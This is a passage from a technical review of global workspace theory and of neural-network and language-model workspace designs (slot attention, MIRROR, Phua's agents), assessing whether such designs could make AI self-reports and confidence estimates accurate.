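These faults would need different engineering fixes. Someone who misses the swap lacks access to the original choice or has lost it, while someone who notices and still explains the wrong picture has that access but doesn't use it. Eight of the ten silent participants in the first experiment said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. A better workspace would not have helped them, because they had misunderstood what the experimenter wanted. A machine could likewise have accurate information about its own state in its workspace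 and still give whatever answer seemed to suit the question.

### Contents and processes

Choice blindness experiments grew out of an older dispute. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues called the 1977 paper perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but said that no experimental programme had continued its work. They proposed choice blindness as a way to do so.

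Choice blindness experiments can show a mismatch between choice and explanation for an individual, because the researcher knows which face each person pointed to. The older studies could show this mismatch only across a group. If a group's choices shift with some factor that nobody mentions, at least some of the explanations must be incomplete, but it is hard to say whose.

Magicians rely on the same weakness when they "force" a card. As *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) describes, the performer steers a spectator towards one option, and the spectator reports having chosen freely. The spectator can name the card correctly but is wrong about how they came to pick it.

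The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied a more drastic case, in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. If an experimenter shows an instruction only to the right half, the patient may carry it out and then, when asked why, give a plausible reason unrelated to the instruction. The speech system never received the instruction. This supports the premise about broadcasting, since the reports go wrong where a route for information is missing. It also shows that a reporting system may not detect that it lacks the relevant information, whereas patients with blindsight at least say that they saw nothing.

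People are sometimes right about themselves. Dehaene and Naccache accept that genuine introspection exists, but say that it is largely restricted to slow computations carried out one step at a time. Workspace theory suggests that people can report these steps because each intermediate result briefly occupies the workspace. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head, for example, may first get 60, then 42, then 102, and can report each number. Recognising a friend's face also involves a great deal of computation, but only the result becomes accessible. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) also cites several studies in which people had reasonable access to what was driving their decisions.

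Broadcasting should therefore help most with reports on content. It should help with reports on process only where the process passes through the workspace step by step. Language models make the same kind of mistake as people when they add numbers by one method and then describe the method taught in school.

### Whether speech and action share a source

A bottleneck makes speech and action use the same content only if action cannot bypass it, and in people action can do so by several routes. Typists slow down after errors they have not noticed, and people's hand movements can fit an object's true size even when they report that size wrongly. Dehaene and Naccache group choice blindness with such illusions, as cases where people act differently from how they think they act.

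A designer could close these other routes by making every action depend on the workspace. But fast, specialised circuits would then have to wait for the workspace, which holds very little. The designer would have to decide which actions matter enough to go through it, and the system's reports could be trusted only about those actions.

Even then, modules that receive the same broadcast may use it differently. In the design that Butlin and colleagues describe, the workspace holds a vector, a list of numbers, and each module learns what to do with it. Suppose the module that acts depends mainly on the first ten numbers and the module that speaks depends mainly on the next ten. The report then need not describe what drove the action. The bottleneck doesn't ensure that the two modules use the content in the same way, so training has to.

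### How workspace theory fared in the brain

There is also some reason to expect a workspace to work in a machine if human reports depend on one. But the evidence that the brain has a workspace is less settled than the theory's popularity suggests. Most experiments on theories of consciousness set out to support a theory, and in a review cited by Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) in *Consciousness science*, only 15% ended up challenging one.

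The Cogitate consortium, an international group of laboratories, tried to test workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, more severely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped to set the predictions, and what would count as failure, before neutral teams collected the data. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

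The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry the contents of what people saw, and it did carry some of them. A classifier using data from the implanted electrodes distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy from prefrontal activity (guessing would give 50%) and more than 95% from activity at the back of the brain. But the prefrontal electrode recordings contained no detectable information about which particular object or face people saw, or which way a face was turned. The magnetic sensors did pick up a faint signal about the face's direction (35% correct,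 against 33% for guessing), though it may have leaked from areas further back.

The theory also predicted a burst of ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since what the person is conscious of changes both times. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect it.

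The third prediction concerned communication between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas. The measure both sides had agreed on supported neither theory, although a second, exploratory measure showed connections at about the time workspace theory predicted. Integrated information theory also failed a central test, because the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear.

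Defenders of workspace theory read the results more favourably. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* counts several key predictions as confirmed, including a brief ignition after a picture appears, regardless of how long the picture lasts or whether it matters to the task. It also notes that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, the contrast the theory is mainly meant to explain.

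Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) go further in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, writing that workspace theory doesn't directly predict ignition when a stimulus ends, because ignition would happen only if the person was aware of the ending. Their team, which includes Naccache and two leading supporters of integrated information theory, also expects the workspace to keep a content active for as long as the person is conscious of it, whereas the predictions for Cogitate were that the brain would store it silently between the two bursts.

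The point about visibility is fair, since there was a limit to what the experiment could test. The revised prediction about endings is less convincing. The theory's supporters had agreed to the original prediction, and it is hard to miss a face at the centre of one's view being replaced by a blank screen. Gibbons and colleagues plan a more direct test in monkeys and mice. They will disrupt prefrontal activity and see whether information about the stimulus changes in other brain areas.

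These results weaken the argument from precedent, but they don't show that an artificial workspace would fail. Ferrante and colleagues note that theorists could change their claim about where the workspace is in the brain and keep the computational core, which is the part an engineer would copy. The missing details are the biggest problem for the argument, because people can say which face they saw and which way it was turned. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only categories, either the workspace extends well beyond it or speech gets its details by another route. If speech uses another route, some of the accuracy of human reports comes from something that a copy of the workspace would leave out.

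Some higher-order theories have the same difficulty. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that they make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex if they hold that it supplies the content of visual experience. The difficulty does not arise if the monitor only judges content held elsewhere.

### What a monitor can learn

The limit on reports also applies to monitors. If $W$ is the workspace's content, $C$ is whether that content is correct, and $M$ is the estimate of a monitor that reads only the workspace, then $I(C;M) \le I(C;W)$, so the estimate can't carry more information about correctness than the workspace does. If information about uncertainty is often lost on the way into the workspace, as Dehaene and colleagues think, such a monitor would have little information for judging whether the content is correct. It would do better if it also read the modules that feed the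 workspace, as the reality monitor does. The premise should therefore be that a monitor can estimate the reliability of the content if it can read the evidence behind it.

The human evidence on monitoring is mixed. In the experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people sounded as certain when explaining a choice they had not made as when explaining a real one. Grassi and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each choice before showing them the result. The more confident participants had been, the more likely they were to object to a swap (odds ratios of about 1.5 for photographs and 1.7 for faces). So people had some usable sense of how firmly they had chosen, though it may not show in how certain their explanations sound. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports in its full title that confident confabulation happens when "weak internal variables" support a decision,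 which is when a warning from the monitor would be most useful.

A monitor also needs feedback to learn from. It can learn how confident to be from answers marked right or wrong, but marking an explanation requires knowing what caused the behaviour, and people seldom find this out about themselves. Machines have an advantage because experimenters can use concept injection to produce thousands of examples in which they know the correct report.

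### Self-models that simplify

Attention schema theory gives a reason to expect errors even when a self-model is working as it should. A model of attention is useful because it is simpler than attention itself. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, describe the theory as an account of how attention adapts flexibly to new situations. To support that, the model has to help with control, and a complete description would waste resources. It would also be impossible, since a complete model of the whole system would have to include itself.

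A person relying on an attention schema could correctly say that they were concentrating on an apple. If they added that their mind simply took hold of it, they would be describing the schema's simplified picture, not the competition between signals that drew their attention to the apple. Dehaene and Naccache take seriously the possibility that human consciousness as a whole is a "fallible inner model" of this kind.

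If the objection is right, a system with such a model should report accurately on what the model needs for control, such as where attention is and where it is about to go, but be vague or wrong about the mechanism. Experimenters can test this by asking the system about both. A designer could also train the self-model directly to support accurate reports about the mechanism, but the comparison system would then need the same training.

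### Access and the moral objection

Some people would object to building these systems at all. The four workspace conditions come from a list that Butlin and colleagues drew up to help judge whether an AI system might have experiences, so a designer who meets them to improve a system's reports also makes it a stronger candidate for consciousness. If workspace theorists are right to identify consciousness with access, the designer might create something whose interests matter morally. The usual reply is to confine one's claims to access, as Juliani and colleagues do. They argue that one can at least imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. This reply answers the scientific question well, because self-reports can be tested without taking a view about experience, but it doesn't answer the moral question of whether to build the system. A designer who shares the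 worry has a reason to try a plain confidence output first, and to add a workspace only if it makes the reports measurably better.

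## Designs that broadcast through a shared workspace

A workspace can improve a system's reports only if the trained system uses it. Engineers have built workspaces at two levels. Some put the workspace inside a neural network, as a small set of numbers through which the network's larger parts exchange information. Others build it around an unmodified, already trained language model, as a short text that the model reads and writes over repeated calls. Most of these engineers wanted to improve task performance, and their experiments measured that.

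### The sparse bottleneck

One early proposal did have reports in view. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, suggested giving a learning system two internal states of very different sizes. The large one, $h_t$, summarises almost everything the system currently represents. An attention mechanism picks a few elements of it to form a small "conscious state", $c_t$, and a further network turns that state into an utterance, $u_t$:

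$$h_t = F(s_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad u_t = U(c_t, u_{t-1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$, and $z_t$ is random noise, which lets the system produce different thoughts about the same situation. The "prior" of the title is the designer's assumption, built in before training, that a useful thought involves only a few concepts. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), Bengio took the idea partly from workspace theory and partly from Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

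A sentence also involves only a few concepts, so Bengio expected a fairly simple transformation to turn $c_t$ into words. He thought this would make it easier for a trained system to communicate its high-level state, and offered it as a response to the common worry that deep networks can't explain themselves. But easier communication wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because the proposal contains no training signal that rewards an utterance for matching $c_t$, and Bengio expected some of the content to be lost in the wording.

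Bengio also saw a difficulty in training the attention mechanism. If the system is rewarded only for correct predictions, it will learn to attend to things that are trivially predictable. A system rewarded only for accurate self-reports would similarly learn to report whatever was easiest to get right. He left open what the mechanism should be trained on instead, and the paper has no experiments.

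### Writing to slots and reading them back

Goyal, Didolkar, Bengio and colleagues (2021) built and trained a bottleneck of this kind in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. They call the parts that share information "specialists". In one version, each specialist is a small recurrent network. In another, which uses the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, each specialist is a position in the input, such as a patch of an image. Normally every specialist in these networks exchanges information directly with every other. Goyal and colleagues replaced these direct exchanges with a workspace of a few slots, each holding a vector.

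At every step, the specialists first write to the slots. Let $M$ be a matrix with one row for each slot, and $R$ a matrix with one row for each specialist's current state. Three learned matrices turn the slots into queries and the specialists' states into keys and values:

$$Q = M W^q, \qquad K = R W^e, \qquad V = R W^v, \qquad \tilde{M} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_e}}\right) V .$$

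Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ is a score for how well one specialist's key matches one slot's query. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_e}$, where $d_e$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax turns each slot's scores into weights that add up to one, and the queries come from what the workspace already holds, as in the design that Butlin and colleagues describe.

Suppose three specialists have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a particular slot, after the division. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so every specialist has some influence. Goyal and colleagues also tried a stricter competition, top-$k$ selection, in which only the $k$ specialists with the highest scores may write. With $k = 2$, the third specialist drops out, the remaining exponentials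 add up to 10.107, and the weights become 0.731 and 0.269.

To see what ends up in the slot, let the values on offer be single numbers: 1, 0 and 2. The soft competition writes 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 2 = 0.845, and about a fifth of that comes from the specialist with the lowest score. Top-two selection writes 0.731, all of it from the first specialist. Two gates then blend the new material with the old:

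$$M^t = I \times \tanh(\tilde{M}) + F \times M^{t-1}.$$

The network computes the input gate $I$ and the forget gate $F$, both numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and the slots' previous contents. If both gates are 0.5 and the slot previously held 0.4, then after top-two selection it holds 0.5 × 0.624 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.512. A little over 60% of this value is new, and the rest is left over from earlier steps. To report accurately which modules it was drawing on, such a system would have to give proportions and mention those earlier steps.

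The broadcast uses the same mechanism in the opposite direction. Each specialist $k$ forms a query $\hat{q}_k$ from its own state, compares it with a key $\hat{\kappa}_j$ for each slot $j$, and adds a weighted mix of the slots' values $\hat{v}_j$ to its state:

$$s_{kj} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\hat{q}_k \cdot \hat{\kappa}_j}{\sqrt{d_e}}\right), \qquad h_k \leftarrow h_k + \sum_j s_{kj}\, \hat{v}_j .$$

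This arrangement also takes less computation. Comparing a hundred specialists with one another takes 10,000 comparisons per step. If they communicate through eight shared slots instead, they need 800 comparisons to write and 800 to read.

### What the slots improved

Goyal and colleagues tested the design on a range of visual tasks. Transformers with a workspace learned faster and became more accurate than ordinary ones at spotting equilateral triangles and answering questions about coloured shapes. In a video task called CATER, which requires working out which grid square an object ended up in, an ordinary Transformer was right 70.8% of the time, a larger one 70.2%, and one with a workspace 71.3% with soft competition or 71.1% with top-five selection. The larger network's score suggests that extra parameters don't explain the workspace's gain, but that gain was only about half a point. The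 bottleneck was also mild, because only ten inputs shared the eight slots.

Top-$k$ selection is the closest this design comes to ignition's all-or-none entry, because each specialist either writes to the workspace or contributes nothing. It was no better than soft competition at finding the object, so the sharp boundary that many workspace theorists emphasise had no obvious benefit in that task.

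The size of the workspace mattered more. Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to a network that predicts the paths of bouncing balls, and measured how well the network told the balls apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. Adding slots to allow more detailed self-reports might therefore make a system worse at its task.

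Goyal and colleagues also trained networks on one Atari game and then another, for 36 pairs of games. With a workspace, the median score was 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on the second. They attribute this to better transfer from the first game to the second and less forgetting of the first.

None of these experiments asked the network to report on itself. Such a test would be easy to set up, because the write weights fully record how much each specialist contributed. An experimenter could train an additional output to name the main contributor, and then check its answers against that record. Speech and action could still draw on different contents in this design, because each specialist reads the slots with its own query.

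In *Causal Latent Workspaces for Looped Transformers*, Zaznov (2026) put a four-slot workspace into small language models that run the same block of layers four times. Between runs, each position in the text reads a summary of everything up to that point. Zaznov compared this design with five others that had nearly identical parameter counts and the same amount of training. At 102 million parameters, the workspace version had the lowest perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next) on all three text collections, by 0.7% to 1.1%. At 0.9 million parameters, it had the lowest perplexity on two of the three. The controls are unusually careful, but the experiment measured only how well the models predict text.

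### A workspace that translates between modules

Slots work well when all the specialists train together, because they can develop a common format. It is harder to connect networks that are already trained, such as one for images and one for text. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) proposes connecting them through a "global latent workspace". A latent space is a layer of a network whose numbers capture the main features of an input. Each module has its own, and the workspace is another latent space that translates between them. It needs roughly as many dimensions as one module's space, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all of them together, which makes it a bottleneck.

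Attention selects which modules are connected to the workspace at any moment by matching a query that reflects the current task against a key from each module. An especially strong or surprising signal carries what VanRullen and Kanai call a "master key", which lets it enter the workspace regardless of the query. The workspace then translates the incoming information into every module's format and holds the translations as internal copies. If the vision module recognises a tiger, the word "tiger" and a plan to run away both form in the workspace. The system acts on either one only if the relevant module, speech or motor, is connected at that moment.

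Broadcasting in this design makes information available to a module without ensuring that the module uses it. The system might run from a tiger without reporting it, or report the tiger without running. Its designer would have to make sure the speech module was connected whenever somebody asked for a report.

The translations come from four training objectives, which Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, introduced. Take two modules, A and B, with states $a$ and $b$ that represent the same thing, such as a picture of a 3 and the label "3". Encoders $e_A$ and $e_B$ carry states into the workspace, and decoders $d_A$ and $d_B$ carry them out again. The first objective is contrastive, which means that it pulls $e_A(a)$ and $e_B(b)$ together and pushes apart states that don't match. The other three are errors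 for training to reduce:

$$\underbrace{\lVert d_B(e_A(a)) - b \rVert^2}_{\text{translation}}, \qquad \underbrace{\lVert d_A(e_A(a)) - a \rVert^2}_{\text{half cycle}}, \qquad \underbrace{\lVert d_A(e_B(d_B(e_A(a)))) - a \rVert^2}_{\text{full cycle}} .$$

VanRullen and Kanai centre their plan on cycles because the two cycle errors don't require matching pairs. A network can learn from unlabelled data to translate from A to B and back so that the input returns unchanged.

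However, a closed cycle does not guarantee a correct translation. A workspace could label every picture of a 3 as "8" and every picture of an 8 as "3", then reverse the swap on the way back. Every picture would return intact despite the wrong labels. Matching pairs of pictures and labels rule this out. For a self-report, the matching pair would be an internal state and a correct description of it. Researchers seldom have such pairs unless they created the state themselves, as in concept injection. A language module that learned to describe internal states from cycles alone might therefore describe them consistently but incorrectly.

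VanRullen and Kanai also note that their workspace may lack the self-monitoring that Dehaene and colleagues call C2, and they leave it to future work. Their paper is a plan and has no experiments.

### Adding by counting

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small system along these lines. It adds two numbers by counting, as young children do. A vision module $V$ supplies the starting digit, an operation module $O$ adds one, and a digit module $D$ gives the answer. A fourth network, the router, sets three gates that add up to one, and the workspace holds the gated sum:

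$$w_t = \sum_{m} g_{m,t}\, x_{m,t}, \qquad m \in \{V, O, D\}.$$

Here $x_{m,t}$ is module $m$'s candidate input to the workspace at step $t$, in the workspace's format, and $g_{m,t}$ is that module's gate. To add 3 to 2, the router should open the vision gate once to put a 2 in the workspace. It should then open the operation gate three times, which changes the 2 to 3, then 4, then 5, and finally open the digit gate.

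In the simplest version, the experimenters designed every module by hand and trained only the router, which learned the right sequence and reached 100% accuracy. In a second version, the starting digit was a handwritten image and the module that adds one had to learn that operation. That version reached 90.0% accuracy.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen then tested the system on numbers they had left out of training. It did better than a standard recurrent network and a Transformer in all but one condition, with fewer parameters. The comparison favoured their system, because they used the hand-designed version, which began with a module that could already add one, while the other networks had to learn arithmetic from examples. The result shows that a router can learn to reuse a skill it has been given, but not that the workspace itself caused the advantage.

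In this system, every intermediate result passes through the workspace one at a time, a property that self-reports need. People are best at reporting slow computations that work this way. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen decoded the workspace into images and could watch a digit climb from 0 to 9. But they read the workspace from outside, and the system could not describe its own steps. In the version with handwritten digits, the router often kept counting after it had given its answer, which filled the workspace with meaningless images. If such a system could report how it got its answer, it might accurately describe workspace contents that had nothing to do with the answer.

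The experiment's closest measure to self-assessment was confidence, tracked as the strength of the system's leading answer over time. Confidence took longer to build when there was more to count. But the analysis covered only trials the system got right, so it can't show whether confidence was lower when it was wrong.

Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, later used the design to transfer a learned behaviour from one kind of input to another without further training. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added a selector that chooses between inputs when some are corrupted. The selector made the system more robust, and it also worked on a type of input it had not encountered before.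 To do this, it must respond to some sign of which inputs are reliable. A reality monitor needs the same information, but the selector uses it only to weight the inputs.

### Whether a trained network uses its workspace

All of these designs give the parts of a network a channel, and training determines how the parts use it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a way to find out how a trained network uses its channel. The test system is a small language model in which one module reads who is holding each object and another reads where each person is. Neither module can answer "Where is the football?" alone, and the workspace is the only connection between them.

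Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu run the model on the first story, but replace the message from the module that knows who holds what with its message from the second. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the receiving module ignores the message, the model answers "room".
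- If the message already contains the finished answer and the receiver passes it on, the model answers "kitchen".
- If the message names Bill and the receiver looks up Bill in its own records, the model answers "hospital".

Four models with this design gave the third kind of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. Other models did not, including two in which a single module could read all the records. Those two answered every test question correctly but hardly used the broadcast. They still got 2,017 of 2,048 answers right when it was silenced, and swapping in another story's broadcast changed none of their answers. He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases, and the other combined the message with its own records in all 512. Measuring accuracy, silencing the workspace and using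 a simpler kind of swap did not distinguish these two models.

The three outcomes have different consequences for self-reports. If the network ignores its broadcast, a report based on the broadcast may have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer. If the broadcast carries only finished answers, a speech module could report the answer but not the steps that led to it. Only the third outcome sends an intermediate step, the name of the person holding the football, through the workspace, where a speech module could read it. Two networks with the same workspace and the same accuracy could therefore differ in what they can report.

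He and Wu also found that competition for the workspace was not essential, since models whose messages all had fixed, equal weights used the broadcast in the same way. Silencing a workspace can make its role look smaller than it is. Two models with a second route between the modules lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512 when the workspace was silenced, but swapping a message redirected 76 and 134. The method also worked on a slot-based workspace like that of Goyal and colleagues. He and Wu suggest that the same logic could be used to test models' reports, but they have not done so.

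### MIRROR, a workspace made of text

Language models already produce reports in fluent English, so the quickest way to study such reports might be to put a workspace around a language model. *Through the Looking Glass* (Hsing, 2026), a paper for the AAAI Spring Symposium, describes a program called MIRROR that does this. One part, the Talker, replies to the user, while another, the Thinker, reflects on the conversation in two stages.

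In the first stage, the model writes three "threads" of notes: one on the user's goals, one on reasoning, and one on facts to remember. In the second, a controller combines them into a first-person narrative of at most 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The controller receives only the threads and its own previous narrative, not the conversation, so it has to compress. It writes a new narrative every turn instead of adding to the old one, a choice Hsing bases on evidence that people reconstruct memories each time they recall them. The program then adds the narrative to the Talker's context.

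Hsing tested seven language models with and without MIRROR on CuRaTe, a set of 1,685 conversations. In each conversation, a user mentions a serious constraint, such as an allergy or a trauma, talks about other things, and then asks about an activity that would conflict with the constraint. A good reply takes the constraint into account. Hsing also gives results for parts of the program in five of the models.

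| Model | Alone | Full MIRROR | Controller only | Threads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 73% | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 72% | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 85% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 82% | 87% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 65% | 82% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 80% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 78% | 71% | 72% |

On average, the full program raised the success rate from 69% to 84%. In the five models with separate results, the controller alone produced most of the gain, raising their average from 67% to 81%, compared with 85% for the full program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with the controller alone than with the full program. Hsing concludes that combining information into one widely available text may be the critical feature.

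A simpler explanation is that writing down the important facts before replying helps a model. None of the versions tested had the model write ordinary notes of the same length, so the results can't separate the benefit of a workspace from that of a reminder. Hsing also did not compare rebuilding the narrative with adding to it. All seven models were dated when the paper came out in May 2026, and newer ones may need less help.

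Hsing emphasizes the pattern of the gains more than their size, arguing that they were greatest where the model had to integrate the most under social pressure. The results by scenario, which cover four models, only partly fit this claim. In the hardest scenario, where three other people's preferences conflict with the user's safety, Gemini improved by 156% and GPT-4o by 60%. But Llama 4 Scout improved most in the easiest scenario (47%, against 19% in the hardest), and Mistral Small improved least in the hardest.

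### MIRROR's narrative as a self-report

MIRROR's narrative closely resembles a self-report. In Hsing's example, a user with trauma from an avalanche asks about a backcountry skiing trip. The controller writes that its understanding of the user has changed, and that its strategy must now put the user's safety ahead of supplying facts. Hsing describes such internal states as fully interpretable because anyone can read them.

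The sentence about strategy is accurate only if the Talker follows that strategy because of it, and the experiments did not check this. The narrative is only one part of the Talker's context, and the Talker might not rely on it. Hsing lists the relation between the narrative and the system's behaviour as a question for future work. According to *MIRROR* (2025), an earlier account of the program, the Talker replies using the latest finished narrative while the Thinker works in the background. A narrative finished after a reply can't have influenced that reply, even if it appears to explain it.

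The narrative also covers only the program's text, not what happens inside the language model. Safety training might stop a model from recommending the ski trip, whatever the controller had written. Users would not see the narrative anyway, because Hsing designed the Talker to keep the internal reasoning out of its replies.

### Other workspaces around language models

*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) divides the work between five roles, all played by language models. An attention node retrieves relevant memories, a generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5. A "meta" node picks the winner and decides whether to think further or reply, and a response node puts the winning thought into words. If recent thoughts become too similar, the program makes the generator's choices more random. Shang presents the design and its prompts but reports no experiments.

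The prompts show how a program can assess itself without passing the result to the component that writes its replies. The response node receives the user's message and the winning thought, but not the critic's scores or the meta node's reasons, and its instructions forbid it to explain the reasoning behind a reply. If a user asked how sure the system was, the response node's answer would be a guess, even though the critic had just produced a score. This resembles the typists who slow down after an error they can't report. In the program, a designer could easily fix the problem by passing the scores to the response node.

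Another of Shang's choices would make self-reports less reliable. At the start of every cycle, the program inserts a fixed description in which the system calls itself "a thinking mind with genuine curiosity about the world". If the system later told a user that it was curious, it would be repeating its instructions, regardless of its actual state.

Other programs borrow from the theory for narrower purposes. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) lists two from 2025: CogniPair, which simulates speed dating and job interviews, and the Unified Mind Model, a general plan for autonomous agents. The tool-routing program uses competition and broadcasting to monitor which external tools are working, but it doesn't monitor its own judgement. He and Wu observe that in agents built around language models, the workspace is text passed from one call to the next,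 so the designer specifies how the parts communicate. Designers can therefore read everything that passes through the workspace, but they can't read the workings of the large network involved in each call.

### How the designs meet the four conditions

Butlin and colleagues' four conditions for a workspace are specialised modules, a bottleneck, global broadcast and attention that depends on the system's state. The designs built so far meet them to different degrees.

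| Design | Specialised modules | Bottleneck | Global broadcast | State-dependent attention | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Yes, though weakly in Transformers, where they are positions in the input | A few slots | Yes | Yes, the slots' contents form the query | Accuracy, learning speed, transfer |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | Yes | Ten numbers | Partly: the vision module sends but doesn't receive | Partly: the router has a memory but doesn't read the workspace | Accuracy, generalisation |
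| Zaznov | No | Four slots for each position | Partly: information only moves forwards through the text | Partly: it depends on each position's state, with no shared hub | Prediction of text |
| He and Wu | Yes | One message per round | Yes | Yes | Accuracy, use of the broadcast |
| Hsing (MIRROR) | Partly: one call to one model writes all three threads | 3,000 tokens | Partly: to the Talker and the next narrative | Partly: the last narrative shapes the next | Retention of context |
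| Shang | Yes, by instruction | One winning thought per cycle | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The networks of Goyal and colleagues and of He and Wu satisfy the conditions best, but neither can describe itself in words. The programs built around language models can, but they resemble the theory less closely. None of the experiments in the table tested whether a self-report was accurate, though Phua did measure confidence in agents that combine a four-slot workspace with a self-model that reads it.

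He and Wu's method could test self-reports directly with one addition. After swapping the message about the football, an experimenter could ask the model whose location it had looked up. The right answer would now be Bill, although the story still says that Jeff has the ball. A model that answered "Bill" would be reporting what it did, while one that answered "Jeff" would be working the answer out from the story, as an outsider might. To test MIRROR in the same way, an experimenter could change the strategy in the narrative before the Talker reads it, then see whether the reply changes and whether the Talker gives the new strategy as its reason.

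## Removing the monitor or the workspace from small agents

Phua's agents are the most direct test so far of whether a workspace and a monitor affect what a system can report about itself. Each agent is a small neural network that moves around a simulated grid. Phua could switch off the workspace or the self-model in a trained agent and run it again with everything else unchanged. Phua silenced the self-model in one experiment, shrank the workspace in a second, and added noise to the workspace's contents in a third.

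### The agents and the betting task

All the agents start with a small image-processing network, which turns a 7-by-7 view of the grid into 151 numbers. In the more complex agents, these numbers go to a recurrent core, a network of 64 units that carries information from one step to the next. The core writes to a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. Another network reads all the slots and chooses one of seven actions.

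At each step, the core's output goes into this workspace's first empty slot, or replaces the contents of the first slot if all four are full, so nothing competes to enter. Phua acknowledges that the agents therefore test limited capacity and broadcasting, but not gating.

The self-model takes 89 numbers as input: 64 from the core, a 16-number summary of the workspace, the agent's scores for its seven possible actions, and two measures of uncertainty. It compresses them into a vector of 64 numbers. A confidence output then computes a single number between 0 and 1 from this vector alone.

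In the first experiment, the agent goes to a stimulus zone, where one of two cues appears briefly, obscured by varying amounts of noise. It then goes to one of two response zones to indicate which cue appeared. On half the trials, a flag then signals the agent to report its confidence, and any value above 0.5 counts as a bet. Phua used the winnings only to score the agents, not to train them.

The agents learned by imitation. A hand-written program that knew the right answers, which Phua calls the oracle, demonstrated the task for 4,000 episodes, and training pushed each agent's choices towards the oracle's. Agents with a self-model had a further training signal for confidence. If $c$ is the agent's confidence, and $y$ is 1 when the answer it is about to give is right and 0 when it is wrong, the error to reduce is

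$$-\left[\,y \ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)\,\right].$$

A confidence of 0.95 incurs a penalty of 0.05 if the answer is right and 3.00 if it is wrong. The average penalty is lowest when confidence equals the actual chance of being right. Because $y$ depends on the agent's own choice, the confidence output is trained to predict the agent's mistakes, not the oracle's. Another training signal rewarded the workspace for keeping information about the cue until the agent had to answer.

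### Silencing the self-model

Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each one intact, then with the self-model's 64 numbers set to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 88.5% to 88.2%. But type-2 AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level of chance. Confidence stayed at about 0.54 whatever the agent had seen. Phua compares this to blindsight, because the agents still answered well but their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right.

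Phua also silenced the workspace and left the self-model running. The self-model's confidence became uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.49, and the agents opted out of 13.6% of bets, compared with 4.4% when intact. The self-model did not become very confident, as it might have with nothing to contradict the agent's choice. The intact agents' AUROC was 0.86 in this comparison, lower than before. A few of them made no mistakes, which leaves the measure undefined, and Phua counted those agents as 0.50.

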